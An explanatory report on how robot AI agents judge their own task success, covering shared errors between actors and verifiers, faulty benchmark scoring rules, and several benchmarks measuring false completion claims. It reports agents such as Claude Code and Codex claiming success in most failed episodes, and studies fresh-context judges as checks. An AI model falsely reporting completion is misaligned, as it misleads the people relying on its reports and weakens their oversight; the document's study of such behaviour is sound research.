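# Whether a robot's acting model can judge its own task success

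## Who decides that a robot has finished, and why shared errors matter

A robot that follows instructions in ordinary language needs some way to tell when the job is over. Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put a cup on a shelf. The arm carries the cup across and the gripper opens, but the cup tips over as the fingers let go. It lies on its side behind the gripper, where the robot's camera cannot see it. The robot reports that the cup is on the shelf, and its record of the job shows nothing wrong: the gripper closed on an object, the arm reached the right spot, and the gripper opened.

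In many current systems, that report comes from the same AI model that chose the movements. Software developers face a milder version of this problem because a program usually comes with tests that anyone can easily rerun. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that physical tasks come without such tests, so someone has to build the judge, and the judge can be wrong. Researchers have paid more attention to acting than to judging. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks and found only three that explicitly assess whether an agent can verify an outcome.

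In this report, the *actor* is the model that chooses the robot's actions. The *verifier* is whatever judges the result of an attempt, which can be the actor itself, another model, a rule applied to sensor readings, or a person. A *completion claim* is the actor's statement that it has done the task.

### Three kinds of actor

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Usually it outputs nothing else, so an experimenter who wants it to judge whether a task is finished has to read that judgment into its movements. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a VLA as having declared completion once its actions stop changing much, while stating that the model itself makes no such decision. *SEES* (2026) describes an exception, a small network attached to a trained VLA that outputs the probability that the task is over. Its training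 labels come from the last frame of each recorded demonstration, so it learns what the end of a demonstration looks like, which is close to checking the result but not quite the same.

A *planner* is a language model that picks skills from a menu one at a time, such as going to the table, grasping the cup or releasing it. SayCan, an early planner from 2022, scores each skill by how well its description fits the instruction and how likely it is to work from the robot's current state. A planner can claim that the task is complete if the menu includes a skill for doing so. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) gives the model four skills, which are moving, looking around, handling objects and reporting. The model uses the last, called "report", to state a final status and a short justification. Because reporting is an action like the others, the model can choose it at the wrong moment.

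The third possibility is a general-purpose model that controls the robot through software tools or by writing programs. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra steered a simulated humanoid to full success in 61 of 100 episodes. Models like this can state explicitly that they have finished. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write robot programs, gives the agent a "done" call and compares that claim with the result of a hidden verifier. The agent never receives the verifier's result. It can also write its own success check into the program, which looks objective because it runs as ordinary code, even though the agent decided what it tests.

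Some robots combine these kinds of system. For example, a planner can call a VLA as one of its skills, and the planner then judges whether the VLA's movements completed the task.

### What an actor and its verifier can share

People may call a check "independent" in several senses, because an actor and its verifier can share four things: *weights*, the trained numbers that make up a model; *context*, the text and images a model has taken in during the job; *evidence*, the cameras and other sensors they rely on; and a *training signal*, the labels or scores used to train them. An engineer can separate any one of these without changing the others. For example, a new session of the same model starts with a fresh context but keeps the same weights. A rival company's model has different weights, but if it watches through the robot's only camera, it still misses whatever that camera can't see.

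*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, found that scores from the acting model's own internal signals require the fewest resources. But a model that judges its own work rates highly any failure that it does not recognise as one. A different model may recognise the failure, though perhaps less often than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' mistakes overlap more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and also when both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. Both papers studied language models, so they give a reason to expect robot judges' mistakes to overlap but do not measure that overlap.

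An actor's history may bias its judgment of whether it has succeeded. By the end of the job, its context holds its plan and its own remarks along the way, perhaps including one that it has now put the cup down. A judge with a fresh context sees the final pictures without that history, but it also loses useful information, such as an early slip that the last picture no longer shows. A fresh context could therefore help or hurt, and only an experiment can settle which it does for a given task.

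Two different models can still fail together if they rely on the same evidence. In *ReViP*, the experimenters closed a real robot's gripper too early, next to a cup, so that the joint and gripper readings indicated a grasp while the camera showed that there was none. In 46 of 50 trials, the VLA carried on to the goal without the cup. When the experimenters blanked out the readings, it did so in only 17 trials and otherwise went back for the cup, but without them its success rate on the undisturbed task fell from 70% to 40%. Any verifier that trusted the readings would also have reported a cup in the gripper, whatever its weights. When the cup is behind the gripper, the camera can't see it, and a second model given the same image has no more information than the first.

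The training signal is the easiest of the four to overlook. If a verifier's score also served as the actor's reward, training pushed the actor towards whatever the verifier accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. To test for this, Wan and colleagues propose scoring the actor before and after training, both with the verifier that trained it and with a panel of verifiers not used in training, then dividing the panel's gain by the training verifier's gain. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 80% under the training verifier but from 40% to 50% under the panel, the ratio is 0.25, and the panel confirms a quarter of the apparent improvement. Studies of language models have measured such gaps under controlled conditions, but the survey found no equivalent measurement on robots.

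### Counting the mistakes

Take 100 episodes, of which 70 succeed and 30 fail, and a verifier that gives a verdict on each. The numbers are invented.

| | Verdict: success | Verdict: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Task failed | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

A *miss* is a verdict of success on a failed attempt. There are 9 misses in 30 failed attempts, so the miss rate is 30%. A *false alarm* is a verdict of failure on a successful attempt. There are 7 false alarms in 70 successful attempts, so the false-alarm rate is 10%.

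If the actor is its own verifier, the 72 verdicts of success are completion claims, and two more measures apply. The *false-claim share* is the fraction of claims that the actor made in failed episodes, here 9 of 72, or 12.5%. Someone who receives a claim can use this measure to decide whether to believe it. The *claimed-failure rate* is the fraction of failed episodes that the actor ends by claiming success, here 9 of 30, or 30%.

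The false-claim share can change even when the claimed-failure rate does not. If the same actor gets harder tasks, so that 30 episodes succeed and 70 fail, and its reporting habits stay the same, it makes 27 true claims of success and 21 false ones. The claimed-failure rate is still 30%, but the false-claim share rises from 12.5% to 44%. A low false-claim share may therefore reflect accurate reporting or only easy tasks.

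Plain accuracy has the same dependence. In the table the verifier is right 84 times in 100, but one that always answers "success" would be right 70 times. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on successes (63 of 70, or 0.90) with the accuracy on failures (21 of 30, or 0.70), which gives 0.80. The verifier that always answers "success" gets 0.50, the same as guessing. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, used this measure because successes and failures can be very unequal in number. They were testing an early *vision-language model* (VLM), a model that takes images or video with text and answers in text, as a judge of robot behaviour. The best of thirteen VLM-based judges on FailBench, a 2026 benchmark, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

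### When two judges miss the same failure

If we add a second judge and accept a task as finished only when both judges say it is, a failure gets through only if both miss it. If their miss rates are *a* and *b* and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given failure is *ab*.

To allow for overlap, let X be 1 when the first judge misses the failure and 0 when it catches it, and define Y in the same way for the second judge. The chance of a joint miss is the average of XY. By the definition of covariance, that average equals the product of the two separate averages, *ab*, plus the covariance of X and Y. The covariance in turn is the correlation *r* times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability *a* and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(*a*(1 − *a*)). So:

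P(both miss) = *ab* + *r*·√(*a*(1 − *a*)·*b*(1 − *b*))

Here *r* is the *error correlation*, the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same attempts more often than by chance. With *a* = *b* = 0.3, the formula reduces to 0.09 + 0.21*r*. Of the 30 failures, one judge alone misses 9, while two independent judges together miss 2.7 on average. With *r* = 0.5 they miss about 5.9, so half the possible benefit is lost. With *r* = 1 they miss 9, so the second judge adds no benefit.

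When *a* and *b* differ, *r* cannot reach 1, because two judges cannot jointly miss more failures than the better one misses alone. For miss rates of 0.1 and 0.3, *r* can be at most about 0.51. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means nearly complete overlap for these judges, though it would mean only partial overlap for two judges with equal miss rates. Anyone who reports *r* should also report both miss rates.

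Adding a second judge can also increase false alarms. If each judge wrongly rejects 7 of the 70 successes and these errors are independent, the pair rejects 13.3 successes on average, because a rejection by either judge is enough. If both judges reject the same 7 successes, the pair rejects only those 7.

Judges can have correlated errors without having copied anything from each other. Suppose half of the 30 failures are obvious, and neither judge misses them. The other half resemble the cup behind the gripper, and each judge misses them with probability 0.6. Each judge's overall miss rate is still 0.3. Even if the judges' misses on the hard failures are independent, both will miss the same 5.4 failures on average, twice the 2.7 predicted by assuming independence across all 30, and *r* is about 0.43. Changing the model does not make the hard failures easier to detect unless the new model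 receives different input.

Software engineers ran into this problem long before robots had language models. In a method called N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the majority answer is used when all the versions run side by side. The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experimenters ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the others each succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight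 versions failed. If the failures had been independent, about 127 tests would have had joint failures, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults turned up in more than one version. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves common misconceptions behind, but they did not determine which. They also warned against reading too much into one small program, and concluded only that redundancy may help less than the theory predicts.

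A repeat of the experiment with AI programmers supports both halves of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents from several vendors and accepted 48 of the resulting programs. They counted 429 coincident failures, where 115 were expected. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents for which they could compute a correlation, 87 had two programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. Yet a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. One very faulty program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and a vote easily removes such an outlier but cannot remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

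### Where the "true" outcome comes from

Every measure so far depends on knowing which episodes really failed. In an experiment, an *outcome scorer* decides this, either a person who labels episodes or a rule in a simulator. Du and colleagues used human raters and took a majority vote when the raters disagreed. Simulated benchmarks use a few lines of code that read object positions from the physics engine, while a real robot could only estimate those positions from its sensors. Both kinds of scorer make mistakes, and Wan and colleagues note that researchers report the error rates of their raters and rules far less often than the results that depend on them.

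*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) looks for such mistakes in three simulated benchmarks with a total of 142 tasks. Benchmark designers typically check a scoring rule against an expert demonstration, which shows that the rule accepts one correct way of doing the task but reveals little about how it scores half-finished attempts or other correct ways. The audit therefore had a language-model agent read each instruction and scoring rule, write down separately what each requires, and look for situations where the two would disagree. The agent then built those situations in the unmodified simulator and ran the original rule on them. In 183 cases, the rule gave the verdict the agent had predicted. A separate VLM, which saw rendered images of each scene but never the code, rejected about two-thirds of these cases, often because the scene was physically impossible or the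 images contradicted the agent's account. The VLM had both a fresh context and different evidence, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences accounted for the rejections. Human annotators confirmed every remaining defect and found no real defects in a sample of 50 rejected cases.

This left 61 distinct defects in 49 tasks. Forty were what the study calls phantom successes, where the rule accepted an attempt that did not fulfil the instruction. One rule for shaking a bottle was satisfied as soon as the robot lifted it, and another counted a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup. The other 21 were silent failures, where the rule rejected a correct result. One rule rejected a digit 8 because it was rotated 180 degrees, although an 8 looks the same upside down. RoboCasa365's rules were mostly too lenient, RoboDojo's were mostly too strict, and RoboTwin 2.0's were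 often both.

The auditors repaired the rules and rescored the same episodes to see how much this matters for real models. The verdict changed in up to 9.1% of a model's episodes. The 9.1% figure comes from RoboDojo, where they rescored only the 11 tasks with a known defect, so the rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower. On RoboTwin 2.0 they rescored all 50 tasks, and 3.1% to 5.6% of verdicts changed. The ranking of the models stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

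Scoring errors of a few per cent do little harm to a ranking, but they can distort a measure of honest reporting, because false claims may be only a small share of all claims of success. If the scorer wrongly rejected 3 of the 63 successes that the actor correctly claimed in the table above, the measured share of false claims would rise from 9 of 72 (12.5%) to 12 of 72 (16.7%), even though the actor's reports had not changed.

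A scorer can also make the same error as the actor it scores. Several RoboTwin 2.0 rules determine whether the robot has let go of an object from the last command sent to the gripper, not from the position of its fingers. In one test, such a rule counted a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the closed gripper still held it 21 cm above. An actor that treats its own "open" command as proof of release makes the same mistake, and the experiment then counts its false claim as correct.

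## RUIBench: robot agents that claim success after failing

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) mainly tests how the choice of robot controls affects an agent's success, but it also records what the agent claims at the end of each episode. The agent decides when to stop and isn't told the true outcome. Both conditions are needed to measure how often an agent wrongly claims success.

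### Thirty tasks and a hidden verdict

RUIBench has 30 simulated tasks in five groups of six. Each group requires something different: general knowledge (for example, solving the Tower of Hanoi), use of an example the agent has seen (building a toy house from a picture), exploration (finding a fake coin with a balance), quick reactions (Simon Says), or fine adjustments during contact (seating a graphics card in a motherboard). Most tasks use one arm, with a fixed camera and a second camera on the wrist.

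The two actors were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Both are coding agents, which control the robot by calling tools or writing programs. Each agent tried 13 interfaces, or sets of commands for moving the robot. Twelve of these pair one of six kinds of command with one of two ways to issue it. The six kinds are: joint angles, relative movements, small fixed steps, absolute gripper positions, points in a camera image, and whole skills such as picking or placing. The agent either issues one action per arm and waits for the result, or writes a Python program that can string actions together and check the cameras along the way. The thirteenth interface lets the agent choose freely. Claude Code completed 45.3% of its episodes with the worst interface and 80.7% with the best.

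Each model response takes a fixed 8 seconds of simulated time, during which the robot holds still while the rest of the simulated world keeps moving. Bai and colleagues chose 8 seconds because it is close to the 75th percentile of 4,067 response times they measured on three leading models. Using a fixed time prevents a slow server from distorting the comparison. Checking the scene once more therefore uses one reply and 8 seconds, but most agents had enough time left to do so. For example, the task of building a row of dominoes allows 8 minutes, or 60 replies, while a typical episode across all tasks took a little over 20.

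An episode ends when the agent claims completion, gives up, or runs out of replies or time. Reaching the goal does not end it, so the agent has to recognize its own success. A scorer then judges the outcome from the recorded positions of the objects, and the agent never sees the result. To count as a success, an episode must reach the goal state, follow the rules of the task (such as making only legal moves in the Tower of Hanoi), and pass an audit for simulation errors, such as an object that jumps more than 3 cm without being touched. The audit could cause an honest claim of success to be scored as false, since no agent could be expected to spot a fault in the simulator. Bai and colleagues do not say how often this happened.

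### Two rates from the same episodes

The completion figures come from one layout of each task, which each agent attempted with all 13 interfaces, for a total of 390 episodes per agent. Claude Code claimed success in 94.6% of its episodes and Codex in 91.8%. Of these claims, 26.0% were false for Claude Code and 21.8% for Codex. When Claude Code failed a task, it claimed success 82.1% of the time, and Codex did so 70.9% of the time.

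We can work out the underlying counts from these percentages. For Claude Code, 94.6% of 390 episodes is 369 claims of success, and 26.0% of those is 96 false claims. If those 96 are 82.1% of the failures, there were 117 failures and 273 successes. Subtracting the 96 false claims from the 369 claims also leaves 273, so every success ended in a claim. Every Codex success did too.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
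|---|---|---|
| Succeeded and claimed success | 273 | 280 |
| Failed and claimed success | 96 | 78 |
| Failed without a claim | 21 | 32 |
| Total | 390 | 390 |

Both rates therefore have the same numerator. Dividing Claude Code's 96 false claims by its 369 claims gives 26%, and dividing them by its 117 failures gives 82%. The first figure looks tolerable mainly because the agent succeeded in 70% of its episodes. If a fraction *f* of episodes fail, a fraction *c* of those failures end in a claim, and every success ends in one too, then:

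False-claim share = *fc* / (*fc* + 1 − *f*)

With *f* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.821, this gives 0.26. On a real robot, Bai and colleagues found success rates of only 39.4% for Claude Code and 56.9% for Codex on five of the tasks. If we extrapolate the claimed-failure rates from simulation to the real robot, the false-claim share would rise to 56% for Claude Code and 35% for Codex.

The agents did not necessarily recognise the 21 and 32 failures in which they did not claim success. In some of these episodes, the agent may have run out of replies or time. The gap between the two agents' claimed-failure rates is also less certain than 390 episodes might suggest, because each agent was tested on the same 30 layouts 13 times.

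The rates also depend heavily on the test. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same two models on 50 harder tabletop tasks, with "Done" and "Give up" buttons on the control panel. GPT-6 Astra pressed "Done" in only 24% of its failed runs and gave up in the rest, while Claude Opus 5.5 pressed "Done" in 56%. Both rates were lower than in *RUIBench*, but the models' claims of success were less trustworthy because only about a quarter of their runs succeeded. If every success ended in a claim, roughly 40% of GPT-6 Astra's claims and 60% of Claude Opus 5.5's were false.

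*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counted false claims on parts of a task, including cases where the agent moved on to the next part too early. GPT-6 Astra made false claims on 24% of the parts it attempted, and Claude Opus 5, an earlier model than the one in *RUIBench*, did so on 39%. These figures are not comparable with either rate above because the denominator includes both successes and failures, but they show that the problem occurs on more than one benchmark.

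### The same pictures in a fresh context

Bai and colleagues tested whether the agents claimed success because they couldn't see the failure. After the episodes, they gave a judge the last images an agent had received from each camera before claiming completion, along with the task instruction and any accompanying hint. The judge had none of the agent's history and had to decide from the images alone whether the task had succeeded, and give a reason.

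GPT-6 Astra judged both agents. Codex also used GPT-6 Astra as its acting model, so its judge had the same weights but a fresh context. Claude Code's judge had a fresh context and different weights.

The judge recognised 80.9% of Codex's false claims and 70.2% of Claude Code's (consistent with 38 and 33 out of 47 each). In 92.1% of the recognised claims for Codex and 69.7% for Claude Code (consistent with 35 of 38 and 23 of 33), the agent had not taken another look before declaring success. The agents already had pictures of the result, though, because the software returns new images from all cameras after every reply that moves an arm.

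A judge that rejected everything would also recognise every false claim, so false alarms matter. On the same tasks, the judge wrongly rejected 1.3% of Codex's true completions and 4.6% of Claude Code's. These rates are low partly because Bai and colleagues excluded six tasks on which the judge had rejected many true completions. They also excluded a T-shirt-folding task on which neither agent had succeeded, which left 23 of the 30 tasks.

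There are good reasons for leaving out those seven tasks. A final picture cannot show whether the robot played the right tune on a xylophone, or how it identified the acid among three identical beakers. In the T-shirt task, a 2 cm misalignment spans only about eight pixels in the head camera's image. But if each agent made 47 false claims on the 23 remaining tasks, the omitted tasks account for 49 of Claude Code's 96 false claims and 31 of Codex's 78. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how many of these a fresh judge would have caught, and they make up about half of Claude Code's total.

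On the tasks where it works, such a judge could catch most false claims. Each agent ran 299 episodes on the 23 tasks and made 47 false claims, so it had at most 252 true completions. If the robot's owner accepted a claim only when the judge agreed, the owner would accept 9 of Codex's false claims instead of 47 and wrongly reject about 3 of its true completions. For Claude Code, the owner would accept 14 false claims instead of 47 and wrongly reject up to 12 true completions.

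The Codex result is more informative about context and weights. With the same weights, and with images the agent already had, the model recognised four-fifths of the failures it had previously claimed as successes. Neither missing evidence nor an inability to interpret the images can explain the false claims it recognised, so something about the situation in which it made them must have mattered.

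The result for Claude Code doesn't show whether different weights help, because the context changed at the same time. The lower figure of 70.2% also doesn't show that a different model is a worse judge, because the two agents failed in different ways and the gap amounts to five claims. Having Claude Opus 5.5 also judge its own final images in a fresh context would help separate the effects of weights and context.

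We also cannot calculate the error correlation defined earlier. The judge missed 9 of 47 failures that Codex had claimed as successes. We would also need its miss rate on the failures that Codex did not claim as successes, but Bai and colleagues report no verdicts on those.

### What changes when the history goes

The actor's context differs from the judge's in several ways. The actor has a long record of its own plans and actions. It is choosing what to do next, and may call the completion tool without considering whether the task succeeded. The judge gets a short input and a direct question. Bai and colleagues changed all of this at once, and they never asked the actor, with its history intact, the same question about the same images.

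Two examples suggest that the actor sometimes sees the problem and claims success anyway. In the domino task, Codex reported placing four upright dominoes in a chain and added that a blue one had fallen over. The fresh judge saw that the fallen domino was the one nearest the pendulum, so the pendulum could not set off the chain. In a chess task, Codex reported that it had captured the king and put its knight on the king's square, though the knight was lying on its side. According to the judge, the knight was near the edge of the board, not on that square.

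In the first example, the actor noticed the fallen domino but either did not understand what it meant or used the completion call to mean "I have stopped". A person who read the actor's whole message would learn about the domino, but software that checked only for the completion call would record a success.

*FEIJOA* (2026), a system for mobile robots, comes closer to separating these possibilities. Its developers took 20 failed attempts at placing or wiping from trials with Spot, a four-legged robot, rebuilt the agent's context up to the moment after each failure, and ran the model again from there. With only a status message in text, the agent treated the failed step as done in 9 of the 20 cases. With pictures from before and after the action, it did so in 6. When it also received the verdict of a separate verifier, it did so in 2. The developers attribute the verifier's success to being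 asked a direct question and given nothing else that might bias its answer. But their sample favours the verifier, because they found the failures by checking its verdicts of failure by hand, which excluded any failure it had missed.

Experiments on text suggest that removing the history may not be enough by itself. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had the model that wrote the pieces look for mistakes. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are correct. A fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. In both cases the model was asked directly to find errors. If the same pattern holds for robots, asking directly may account for more of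 the gain than removing the history does, but none of these studies tested that on a robot.

However, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that language models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from outside. The shortfall averaged 64.5% across the main set of models, all of which are now old.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song's follow-up on the same texts, tested a reviewer with different weights. It found no significant difference between a strong model from another developer and a fresh session of the original model, though the two found partly different errors. Together, one review from each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model in fresh sessions. But two reviews by the other developer's model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from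 using a more capable reviewer rather than from combining models.

### Fewer replies and a higher claimed-failure rate

Agents made most of the recognised false claims without looking again, so agents that look less often might make more of them. Bai and colleagues compared three ways of issuing commands, running Claude Code for 90 episodes with each. In the first, the agent issued one action at a time and received new images after each. In the second, it sent a sequence of actions and saw the results only at the end. In the third, it wrote full programs, which could check the cameras between actions without a new reply from the model.

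| | Single actions | Action sequences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median replies per episode | 29 | 16.5 | 14 |
| Success rate | 57.8% | 65.6% | 75.6% |
| Claimed-failure rate | 71.1% | 77.4% | 86.4% |
| False claims / failures | 27 / 38 | 24 / 31 | 19 / 22 |

The claimed-failure rate rises as the model gets fewer chances to inspect the scene between actions. But the last row, calculated from the percentages, shows that false claims fell from 27 to 19. The rate rose because failures without a claim fell by a larger proportion, from 11 to 3. An agent that issues one action at a time is more likely to run out of replies, which ends the episode without a claim of success. With so few failures, chance could also explain much of the rise. These figures therefore don't establish that looking less often made the agent a worse judge.

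Sharma and colleagues saw something similar when they gave GPT-6 Astra a recording of one successful attempt. Its average score on five tasks rose from 53.5% to 73.0%, largely because it ran out of time less often, but the number of trials that ended in a false claim stayed at 12. A richer visual interface, which let agents examine the scene from more angles before moving, reduced wrong claims by only 4 to 5 percentage points.

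### Why a good grasp does not mean a finished task

A more direct remedy is to check each action as the robot performs it. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks for grasping and placing, based on the robot's own readings and cameras. The checks agreed with human labels in 88.6% of 149 cases. They agreed more often on grasps (97.3%) than on placements (80.0%).

The experimenters then ran 60 episodes with no checks, 60 in which the agent received a report of any failed action, and 60 in which the system also tried to correct it. The claimed-failure rate fell from 87.5% (14 of 16 failures) to 81.2% (13 of 16) and then to 75.0% (15 of 20). The number of false claims hardly changed. The last rate is lower because there were four more failures, as success fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. Automatic correction recovered a failed grasp in only 2 of 32 attempts.

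Even perfect checks on grasping and placing would leave many failures undetected. A robot can place a chess piece firmly on the wrong square. It can place a domino correctly and knock it over two actions later. Other tasks depend on pushing, pressing or turning, which these checks do not cover.

Small chances of error also add up. Suppose each piece that passes its check still has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all seven pieces of a tangram puzzle are right is then 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

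Some systems therefore check the whole task separately. *Goal2Skill* (2026) checks the overall goal after the last planned step, even if every step has passed. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if it meets the original goal and respects the constraints on how the robot may reach it. The second condition catches failures like those in *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, where a robot can complete every subgoal and still fail by breaking a rule about their order. A picture of the final scene would not reveal such a failure, so the verifier needs a record of the whole attempt.

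In one real-robot episode in *RUIBench*, Claude Code had to stand up a row of dominoes that would topple into a toy. It wrote a program that placed all three dominoes without checking the spacing between them, and after 5 replies it claimed the task was complete. Only the blue domino fell, and it fell sideways. On the same layout, Claude Code also built the row one action at a time, looking at the result after each. That took 27 replies, and the whole chain toppled into the toy.

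## CodeActionBench and VIGIL: what separates doing a task from reporting it correctly

In RUIBench, GPT-6 Astra ended 71% of its failed episodes by claiming success. The model also ran in OpenAI's Codex software in *CodeActionBench*, another simulated benchmark, but there it claimed success in only 3 of 20 failed attempts. Either result alone would be a poor guide to how far to trust the model's reports.

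### A yes-or-no answer at the end of the attempt

CodeActionBench has 25 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as hanging a mug on a rack, stacking three bowls or opening a microwave. Each agent tries each task three times with the same layout, for 75 attempts in total. The agent gets colour images from a head camera and two wrist cameras. It can also read the measured positions of the arms, the gap between the fingers, and which fingers are touching something, but not what they are touching.

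The agent is instructed to call "done" when the task is complete or when it cannot proceed. The call includes a written report and a true-or-false field named "success_claim". An agent that gives up also calls "done" but sets this field to false, so stopping and claiming success are separate decisions.

The hidden verifier then reads the outcome from the simulator. In 21 tasks it checks the final state, and in the other four, such as ringing a bell, it checks whether a required event happened along the way. CodeActionBench adapted the verifier's rules from RoboTwin 2.0, one of the benchmarks in which Song and colleagues found faulty scoring rules. RoboTwin ends an episode as a success as soon as its condition holds, so a robot can get credit for a state it only passes through. In CodeActionBench the robot can keep moving after it meets the condition, so in the 21 final-state tasks the result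 must still be intact at the end.

The designers also made the instructions and rules match. For example, RoboTwin's height check for putting bread in a skillet could accept bread that the gripper still held above the pan, so the new rule requires that neither gripper touch the bread. Clear instructions probably also reduce false claims, since an agent that understands the goal is less likely to stop at the wrong result.

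The three most successful set-ups reported their own task results as follows. Claude Opus 5 appears twice because the experimenters ran it in both Anthropic's Claude Code and their own software for connecting models to the robot.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Claude Opus 5, benchmark's software | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Succeeded, claimed failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
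| Succeeded, no claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Failed, claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failed, admitted failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed, no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

Over all failed attempts, the claimed-failure rates are 15% (3 of 20), 34% (13 of 38) and 27% (11 of 41). Every attempt in this table without a claim hit a limit on tool calls or simulated time before the agent could answer. Counting only the failures in which it did answer, the rates are 18% (3 of 17), 48% (13 of 27) and 48% (11 of 23), so the two Opus set-ups match. Changing the software changed how often Opus hit a limit, but apparently not how often it was wrong when it answered.

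These samples are small, and a single scoring error could move GPT-6 Astra's rate from 18% to 12.5%. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 43% for GPT-6 Astra's 17 answers and from 29% to 68% for Opus in the benchmark's own software, so the two intervals overlap. The answers are not really independent, though, because GPT-6 Astra's 20 failures come from only ten tasks, and nine of those failures come from three tasks that it never solved.

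Still, the result counts in favour of letting the actor judge. If we treat each agent as the verifier of its own work and exclude attempts without a claim, GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy is 0.90, and the Opus set-ups get 0.76 and 0.74. GPT-6 Astra gave these verdicts after planning and acting, so doing the work evidently doesn't always stop a model from detecting its own failure.

### Failures that end without an answer

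The choice of denominator can matter a lot, as the other six set-ups show. Across all nine, 491 attempts failed. Of these, 74 ended in a false claim of success, 72 in an admission of failure, and 345 in no claim at all. The rate of false success claims is therefore 15% if we divide by all failures, but 51% if we leave out those that ended in no claim.

Claude Sonnet 5 is the extreme case. It made only one false claim in 73 failures (1.4%), but it made no claim at all in 70 of its 75 attempts, nearly always because it had hit a limit. Tight limits can therefore make a weak agent look honest by stopping it before it makes a claim. CodeActionBench allows 14 tool calls for each minute that an expert would need, plus at least 60 seconds of robot movement. This was enough for GPT-6 Astra, which never reached the call limit, but too little for most of the weaker models.

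*RoboQuest* (2026), a benchmark in which robots must search for things and test them, shows the same two errors in ending a task. Some models submitted an answer too early, while others used up their budget of decisions. The five models succeeded in 72–81% of attempts when the experimenters tested their physical skills separately, but the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 23.2% of the full tasks. Poor execution accounted for about a fifth of the failures.

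CodeActionBench also shows that requiring a true-or-false answer is not enough to make reports truthful. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash made 19 false claims of success and 18 correct claims. It succeeded 15 times, so if it claimed all its successes, it admitted only 3 failures and falsely claimed success in 86% of the failures for which it gave an answer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, using the same software and the same "done" call, succeeded less often, 11 times, but made 23 correct claims. At least 12 of those must have been admissions of failure, against 6 false claims, so its rate was at most 33%.

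### One model on four benchmarks

GPT-6 Astra is the actor in four of the benchmarks covered so far. The table shows how often it reported success in failed episodes that it ended itself.

| Benchmark | How it could admit failure | False claims among failures it ended itself |
|---|---|---|
| *CodeActionBench* | "success_claim" set to false | 18% (3 of 17) |
| ICLWorld | "Give up" button | 24% |
| RUIBench, Bai and colleagues | giving up | at least 71% (78 of at most 110) |
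| RoboARCade, Sharma and colleagues, colour and depth images | saying it could not do the task | 81% (25 of 31) |
| RoboARCade, richer visual interface | saying it could not do the task | 95% (20 of 21) |

The RUIBench figure is a minimum because some of the 32 failures without a claim may have ended when the agent ran out of replies or time. The two RoboARCade rates include episodes that the agent ended by saying it could not finish, which Sharma and colleagues counted separately. There were six with the plainer images and one with the richer interface. Meanwhile, the share of claims that were false fell slightly, from 38% (25 of 66) to 33% (20 of 60).

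The richer interface helped more with judgements in the middle of a task than at the end. With it, GPT-6 Astra left a part unfinished 48% of the time when moving from one part of the task to another, down from 59%. For Anthropic's Fable model, the rate fell from 59% to 32%. Better views may help an agent notice an unfinished part while it still has work to do in the scene, but help less once it is ready to stop.

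The range from 18% to 95% could come from differences in how the agent reports, the budget, or the tasks themselves. The model is the same in every row, and Codex ran it in both CodeActionBench and RUIBench, although its version and settings may have differed. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between those two tests, even with only 17 answers.

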